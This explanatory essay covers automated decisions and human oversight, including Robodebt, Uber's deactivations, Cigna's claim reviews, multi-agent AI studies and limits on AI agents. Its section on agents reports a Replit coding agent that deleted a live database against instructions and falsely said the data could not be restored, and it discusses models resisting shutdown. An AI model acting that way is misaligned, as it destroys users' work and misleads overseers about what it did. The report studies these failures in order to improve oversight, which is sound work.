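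The settlement that the department filed in November 2025 restricts the data RealPage's software can use and makes it easier for landlords to reject its recommendations. The software generally can't use competitors' nonpublic data when calculating rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The company can't obstruct overrides or reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and any limits on price movements must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages under this deal.

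A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Several landlords have also settled with the government, including Willow Bridge (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). In a separate case brought by renters, another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 15 filing (described in Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants in those settlements deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements therefore restrict how RealPage's software works without establishing when shared pricing software is illegal.

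### Drafting a statement people can accept

A coordinator can also propose wording for a group to agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes and selects the highest-ranked drafts. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

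The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one participant acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators, although the machine took seconds and the humans took minutes.

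Discussion through the machine also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. However, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything particular to the machine.

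Participants could reject any statement, but the system determined which ones they saw. Suppose four people would rate draft A at 7 out of 7 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate draft B at 5. A rule that maximises the average chooses A, with 5.8, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person chooses B. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the system's creators, discusses this choice and other ways the system could treat people unequally. The 2024 system removed exact duplicate drafts but had no special mechanism to make the drafts cover the range of opinion, and a compromise that no draft contains can't win. The model may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so their simulated votes would represent them less well.

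Minorities fared better in the tests than these risks might suggest. People holding the minority view made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. The same team also tested the system on a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, and found a similar rise in agreement and some shifts in opinion across the groups. For instance, the share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts, but that analysis was exploratory, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiments.

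Critics have mostly questioned the objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may undermine the free discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The creators reply that a statement can set out a disagreement fairly, and that people can endorse it without sharing a single view. That answers part of the criticism, but a system that selects for endorsement will still tend to favour wording that few people object to. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves warn that in much larger groups this could produce short, bland statements.

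### Coordinating AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can compare different kinds of coordination while keeping the participants the same. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching 95% of cases meant giving a $4,000 treatment to at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test patients, which pushes the average to at least $1,445.

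A single agent usually favoured safety more than the team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Teams often did what the manager had assigned, but nobody checked the finished program. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the single agent's safety advantage on the sepsis job disappeared. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news job. Another AI model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it was also shown each run's outcome, which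 could have biased its labels.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. On the sepsis job, telling the manager to write a safety specification for everyone raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points over the ordinary team. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety raised it by 26, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, whereas the safety lead got them to test and repair the whole program. The lead could change any file, so its influence went beyond advice. Higher safety scores came with higher costs, and the researchers used the single agent's balance between the two as their standard.

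*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents in which each agent worked for a different user and competed with the others for a limited resource. It compared these teams with one shared agent that served every user, across 77 scenarios. In one set, between 4 and 16 users had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small to run them all. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible total value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

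As an alternative to merging everyone's requests into one agent, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, both kinds of team also beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight. The advisory lead resembles the traffic system in Chicken, because the agents could ignore it and still did better with it.

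Sometimes a shared rule was enough to coordinate separate agents. In another test, four users wanted software changes merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, and a shared agent achieved 92%. The separate agents' score rose to 97% when they were told the release manager's order of priority and a lead dropped the last change in that order. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. These scores measure the total value for the group, so a high score doesn't mean a good result for the user whose change came last. The release manager's order determined who that user was.

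## Systems that carry out decisions

People who receive a coordinator's proposal can turn it down before anything happens to them. When a system carries out a decision itself, the people affected don't have that chance, and they often find out afterwards, from a letter or a missing payment.

When no official examines a case before the system acts, E in Aghion and Tirole's formula is 0. The system's real authority then equals e, the share of cases on which it acts, at least until somebody complains.

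### From a rule to a stopped payment

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to stop payments to people who miss a medical assessment. Somebody had to translate a statute into the rule the software applies. Under the statute, payment stops if a claimant misses an assessment "without good cause". A simple program can't judge causes, so the programmer makes it stop the payment if nobody has entered a reason within five days. A claimant in intensive care has good cause, but the program will still stop the payment if nobody enters the reason in time.

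The trigger is the event that sets off the rule, here a clinic's record that the claimant didn't attend. The rule also runs if a receptionist ticks the wrong name. The software then uses its credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it into the payment system, to change the claimant's status, and that night's payment run leaves her out. A letter reaches her four days later. After she spends a morning on the phone, an official restores the payment and adds what she missed. By then her rent payment has bounced and her bank has charged her for it, and the official can't undo either.

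Sending the letter earlier would help her more than a faster phone line. If it went out two weeks before the payment stopped, she could correct the receptionist's mistake by phone without missing a payment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits didn't depend on financial need. Waiting to stop payments also costs money, since the agency keeps paying some people who aren't entitled to them.

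### What software can do and what it may do

Technical permission is what a computer system lets an account do, and legal authority is what the law or a contract allows. When software tries to stop a benefit payment, the payment system checks the software's credentials but not whether the statute allows that claimant's payment to stop. A contractor's forgotten test account could therefore cancel thousands of benefits without legal authority, while a minister with the legal power to cancel a benefit may have no login.

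*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows the difference between technical permission to act and the legal right to do so in a private setting. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its customers' accounts to buy ether at about 250 times the market price from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had posted the price automatically. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and easily reversed the trades. But Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible, and the court held that it had broken its contract with B2C2.

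### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from its platform. This happened from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The fraud triggers included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

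The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Uber had also breached Article 13, which requires companies to tell people how they use their data. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaints, attributes the Article 22 finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. The GDPR doesn't stop a company from scoring or removing its drivers, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, but Uber let software do this with no person involved.

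Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator disputes the last point for drivers with low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reported Uber as saying that it *no longer* makes permanent deactivations through automated systems alone. The difference between "never" and "no longer" matters because the fine concerns past conduct. The regulator accepts that Uber has stopped the violations.

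Uber also argues that few drivers suffered, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. It is therefore too narrow to judge the fine by, although about €6.5 million per driver does look out of proportion. The regulator has not published a total. It calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion, so the fine was about 46% of the maximum.

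Drivers' lost income also weakens the argument that suspensions were brief. A driver who earns €150 a day loses €450 in a three-day suspension, and reactivating the account doesn't return the money. The digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. Uber has appealed against the fine, and as of October 8, 2026, no court had given a final decision. Appeals against fines of this size often take years and end in a reduction or a reversal.

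### How Robodebt created false debts

Uber's software acted on suspicions that may often have been correct. But Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, used a calculation that couldn't show whether someone owed money.

People on Australian unemployment benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held totals that employers had reported for a whole year or a period of employment. Robodebt compared the two sets of records and sent letters to people whose figures didn't match. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what they had earned in each one.

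Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Her annual total is 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$600 in each, including the 13 in which she correctly reported earning nothing.

If, for simplicity, her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, earnings of A$600 would reduce it by A$250. The system therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$250 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

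A man who earned A$600 every fortnight of the same year, and hid it during his 13 fortnights on benefits, really would owe A$3,250. His tax record would show the same A$15,600. An agency could reasonably ask both people for their payslips on the basis of the annual total, but it couldn't tell from that total which of them owed money.

Staff used to investigate mismatches like these and could ask an employer for the missing details. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme could handle that many in a week. If a bad rule goes unnoticed for six weeks, staff working at the old rate would apply it to about 2,300 people, and software working at the new rate would apply it to 120,000.

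When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. These figures don't show how many people owed nothing, because some may have been overpaid and averaging couldn't establish who. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay another A$112 million. In September 2025, it agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation.

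The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet left out the need to change the law. In 2018, a law firm again found, in draft advice, that averaging had no proper legal basis, and the department never had the advice finalised. The commission also heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

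The commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. This is a persuasive explanation of the scheme's speed and the burden it put on claimants, but a clerk who averaged earnings by hand would have created equally unlawful debts. Later versions of the scheme made it easier for people to add information but still fell back on averaging when payslips were missing. Human involvement would have helped most if staff had been free to refuse to raise a debt without evidence.

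Individual corrections didn't stop the scheme either. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals set aside debts because averaging didn't prove them. The department didn't appeal, and it went on averaging other people's earnings. Deanna Amato, a local government worker, learned of her alleged debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. When the agency used her payslips, it calculated that she had owed A$1.48. In November 2019, the government conceded her case in the Federal Court, which declared that the debt had no valid basis. Days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

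### When a machine's act counts in law

Unlike Robodebt's notices, which demanded money that people didn't owe, the tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich offered him a concession. The majority in *Pintarich* ruled that the letter was not a decision because there was no human conclusion behind it. That ruling stands because the High Court declined to hear an appeal.

This rule protects public money when a template letter is filled in wrongly, but it could also harm people who receive an unfavourable letter. Australia's main statute on judicial review, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, mostly lets people challenge "decisions". If software refuses a claim and no person has reached a conclusion, an agency could argue that there is no decision to challenge. The claimant might still ask a court to order the agency to decide, or seek a declaration like Amato's, though either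 would be a strange way to contest a letter that looks like a refusal.

Legislatures can use a *deeming clause* to treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 has a similar effect. A claimant then has a decision to appeal against, and the agency can't disown the decision by showing that no person considered it.

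A deeming clause determines who legally made a decision, but it can't make an unlawful decision lawful. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt, but the decisions still lacked evidence of fortnightly earnings. It is also uncertain whether such a clause would have helped Pintarich, because the tax office had set up its software to produce letters, and a court might not accept that the office had arranged for the software to decide anything. Some Australian statutes add a power of correction. The Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, for example, lets an official replace a computer's incorrect decision.

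These clauses are scattered across many Australian statutes. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and independent scrutiny of the rules in the software. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. A narrower reform, made through amendments to the Privacy Act, will require agencies and many companies to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from December 10, 2026. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, including some in which software does a substantial part of the work but not all of it. It wouldn't have required the agency to tell Amato how it had calculated her debt.

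Private law has less difficulty when no human has reached a conclusion, because businesses have long used machines to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that a person uses to act without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The official comments to the Act call an electronic agent a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results. It is not an agent in the ordinary legal sense of someone with legal capacity who acts on another's behalf.

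The Act also protects people who make a mistake when using someone else's program. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can undo the order if the program gave her no way to prevent or correct the mistake, provided she reports it promptly, returns what she received and hasn't benefited from it. In *Quoine*, the court considered a mistake about price in a contract between programs. It looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, since the program itself had no knowledge, and found no reason to cancel the trades.

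An organisation can also be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$812 in damages, interest and fees for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on.

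The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. But it rests on the ordinary reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

Moffatt and Pintarich both relied on a machine's message, but only Moffatt won. Air Canada could owe Moffatt compensation whether or not its chatbot had made a decision, whereas Pintarich's claim required the letter to be an exercise of a power that Parliament had given the Commissioner. Courts are reluctant to let an agency's mistaken statement change what a statute requires, because other taxpayers would bear the cost. That is a good reason not to let a mistaken letter cancel a tax bill, but a weaker reason to make the person who relied on it bear the whole loss. A government could compensate people in Pintarich's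 position for losses from relying on the letter, such as the cost of a loan, without treating the letter as a decision.

### Limits on AI agents

Robodebt followed the same steps for everyone, so an auditor could in principle have read its rules in advance. An AI agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so its owner can't list them beforehand. This makes the limits on its credentials more important.

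In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes without his approval. The agent's credentials still allowed the deletion. It also wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the ones customers depend on. This is a more reliable safeguard than another written instruction because it removes the agent's access to the live databases.

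A *scoped permission* limits an agent to particular actions, records, amounts and times. A shop might let an agent read orders and issue refunds of up to $100 each. With that limit alone, a confused or manipulated agent could issue 10,000 refunds of $99 and lose the shop $990,000. Adding a total limit of $2,000 a day would cap the loss at that amount for each day that nobody notices. The shop should also give each agent its own credentials, so that records show which agent acted and staff can disable it without stopping the others.

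Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that organisations should set an agent's authority in advance and that legal duties should follow from the choice to let it act without review. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, is still working out its approach. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO asked companies in October how they handle issues such as agent security and logging, and who is legally responsible for the personal data that agents use. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, but the call for evidence creates no binding rules.

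Approval is most useful just before an act that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps to complete a job, and eight of them are irreversible, such as sending money or deleting records. At three minutes each, checking all 400 would take 20 hours, while checking the eight would take 24 minutes. A reviewer would have time to check those eight, though she might still miss a mistake.

Deciding which acts are irreversible takes care. Uber could reactivate an account in seconds, so an engineer might class a suspension as reversible, but the driver can't get the lost days back. Artzt and deVadoss warn that when several agents work in sequence, later ones may treat an early mistake as fact and act on it irreversibly before a person has reviewed the whole chain. For example, if one agent wrongly marks a customer as deceased, the error is easy to correct until another agent closes the account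 and a third sends the balance to the estate.

Somebody also has to be able to stop a task that is going wrong. Artzt and deVadoss consider oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to act before harm occurs. The American trading firm Knight Capital had none of this in place on August 1, 2012, when a faulty update made its software send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

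Knight's engineers were trying to find the cause while the orders continued. A named person with the authority and a tested way to shut the system off before anyone found the cause could have saved most of the money. That person also needs to be reachable. If the only manager who can halt a payroll agent is asleep when it starts paying the wrong people, nobody can use the company's power to stop it. The manager also needs to know what happens if the agent is stopped partway, since that could leave half the staff unpaid.

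Some developers are trying to build models that do not resist being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page code should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

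A rule favoring failure would have suited the case of Lemkin's database, where leaving the job unfinished would have done far less harm than deleting the data. But the draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and provides no evidence yet that they will. A deployer can revoke an agent's credentials without the model's cooperation, provided the agent can't issue itself new ones. Training a model to accept shutdown complements revocation, because a model that accepts shutdown is less likely to look for a way around it, and revocation still works if the training has failed.

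## When human review catches errors

The power to stop or correct a system helps only if somebody notices a mistake. Many institutions have a reviewer check the system's results before or soon after they take effect.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and the intention to prevent harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies these conditions to the screens that reviewers use.

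To catch errors, an official who reviews benefit refusals needs information that doesn't come from the system, such as the medical letters behind its one-page summary. She has to know enough about illness and benefits law to recognise a mistake, and have time to look for one. She also needs the power to reverse a refusal without being penalised for it, for example by a target that counts each reversal as a delay. Having more of one of these rarely makes up for lacking another. An expert with ten seconds for each case, for example, will catch few errors.

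### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 50 wrong. Five reviewers working seven hours each have 2,100 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per case. If they catch 40% of the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct results, they fix 20 errors and add 19. Their 35 hours of work reduce the total from 50 errors to 49.

If q is the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct results they wrongly overturn, the share of cases that are wrong after review is

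q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w.

This is lower than q only when c/w is greater than (1 − q)/q. If q is 5%, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. In the example, they are 20 times as likely.

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 50 | 70% | 2% | 34 |
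| 50 | 40% | 0.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 78 |
| 20 | 40% | 2% | 32 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 136 |

Reducing wrongful reversals from 2% to 0.5% helps almost as much as raising the catch rate from 40% to 70%, but managers who worry about missed errors may never measure wrongful reversals. The table also shows that when the software improves, the same reviewers can add more errors than they remove. If the vendor cuts the software's errors from 50 to 20, review increases the total by about 12. An agency should therefore test its review again after each upgrade.

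Counting errors gives each one the same weight. Suppose the reviewers see only refusals, and wrongly refusing a disabled person does five times as much harm as wrongly paying someone. The 20 errors they catch would then have done as much harm as 100 wrongful payments, while the errors they introduce amount to 19 wrongful payments. By that measure, the review in the first row is very useful.

Real reviewers may be less accurate than the ones in the example. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, secretly changed some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the ratings. The reviewers flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every flag reversed a result, review at these rates would reduce errors only for a system that was wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases.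 It would raise the example system's errors from 50 to 123. But disagreeing with a rating is easier than overturning an official decision. The reviewers also benefited from the AI's unaltered ratings and comments, which reduced the average error in their own ratings from 0.87 points to 0.73.

The number of errors reviewers catch also depends on how much they can check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup per brief in the company's accounts, and all of them with nine, enough to check every line. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost, so the full 27-minute check was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. People may search differently from a model, and a wrong figure is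 easier to confirm than a wrong judgement about someone's health. Still, a reviewer with 2.1 minutes per case wouldn't have time for even one such lookup.

### Claim reviews at Cigna

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, while even the hurried reviewers in the example would have needed 10,500 hours.

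Cigna said that PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Doctors working at that speed would rarely overturn a refusal, right or wrong, so the number of errors would stay close to what the software produced.

Patients sued Cigna, and their lawyers accuse it in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) of refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge let some of the patients proceed with claims that Cigna had competed unfairly and breached its duty to run their health plans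 in members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. A company that promises human review can therefore be sued for failing to provide it, even if no general law on AI applies.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. One patient had dropped out that month, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12. According to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties would share witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut. Neither court has decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

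NFP, an insurance broker, describes a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse coverage for care as medically unnecessary, and the clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The requirement to consider the individual patient matters more here, because licensed doctors were already signing Cigna's refusals.

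### Green's case against oversight rules

The Cigna case fits a wider criticism by Ben Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made only by machines, some preserve an official's discretion to depart from an algorithm's output, and some call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Much of the evidence comes from research on automation bias and on people's poor judgment about when to override an algorithm.

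Green's second point is that a promise of human oversight reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can introduce software that it could not otherwise defend. The court in *State v. Loomis*, for example, accepted risk scores partly because judges would remain free to disagree with them. When the software harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say, even though she had little chance of noticing the mistake.

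The last row of the table shows how review can help and still have this effect. A system that gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong would be hard to justify on its own. The reviewers reduce its errors to 136, their best result in the table. An agency could truthfully announce that human review prevents dozens of mistakes a day, even though nearly 14% of the people affected still get the wrong result.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and then to obtain democratic public approval. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly urges American states to ask whether to use AI before asking how. But *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the older approach, human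 review, as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

The best evidence against Green's first step is a randomized trial of 4,681 child protection cases in one American county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families with and without the score.

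The teams didn't simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score helped them piece together a family's history with less effort, which left more attention for the current allegation and recent changes at home. They also had information that the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to model this comparison because a trial group with no human decision-maker was legally and practically impossible. The trial is therefore strong evidence that officials can use advice well, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors. It also meets much of Green's test by giving the county evidence that its arrangement works.

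Another reply is that approval in advance can't replace review of individual cases. A public hearing on benefits software won't reveal that one claimant missed her assessment because she was in intensive care. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear, watching for patterns over weeks so that developers can repair the system, and enforcing legal duties. Like Green, they worry that poor design creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend assigning the work properly, with training, time and tools.

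Public approval can also make a bad system look legitimate. An agency could point to a favourable vote as easily as to an official's signature, and few voters could judge whether a 40% catch rate was good enough. Green's demand for evidence seems more useful than his call for public approval. His criticism is convincing against rules that require a person to be present but don't test which errors that person catches. It is less convincing as a general claim that people can't oversee machines.

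### Promises that leave the review undefined

British organisations vary in how closely they check AI outputs, even though human involvement is generally expected. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Only 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey figures cover all kinds of AI use, including many that make no decisions about people. They depend on what each organisation considered "significant", and they don't show how many errors the checks caught.

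An international commitment can be even vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is narrower because it covers only the start of large operations. In China's account, AI should remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

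An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes, at three seconds each, is involved in the decision, and so is one who spends a day examining a single target and can refuse to strike it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. Leaders' statements rarely contain operating rules, though this one may lead to some. Until then, outside observers would have little basis for judging whether either army was keeping the commitment.

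### Comparing ways to organise review

One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each read 12 classroom scenarios, six with good AI advice and six with misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing the experts' answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who did not. When the advice was good, the odds were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

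That second figure still matters because real systems usually give far more good advice than bad. Suppose officials who see the advice first are right in 80% of cases when it is good and 30% when it is misleading. If they judged first instead, Yan's two ratios would put these figures at about 77% and 45%. In 1,000 cases with 50 misleading recommendations, officials would get seven or eight more of the misleading cases right and about 32 more of the other 950 wrong. The trial was too small to rule out that the true loss under good advice is zero, in which case judging first would be a clear improvement. An agency with a very accurate system should find out whether there is a loss before it adopts the rule everywhere.

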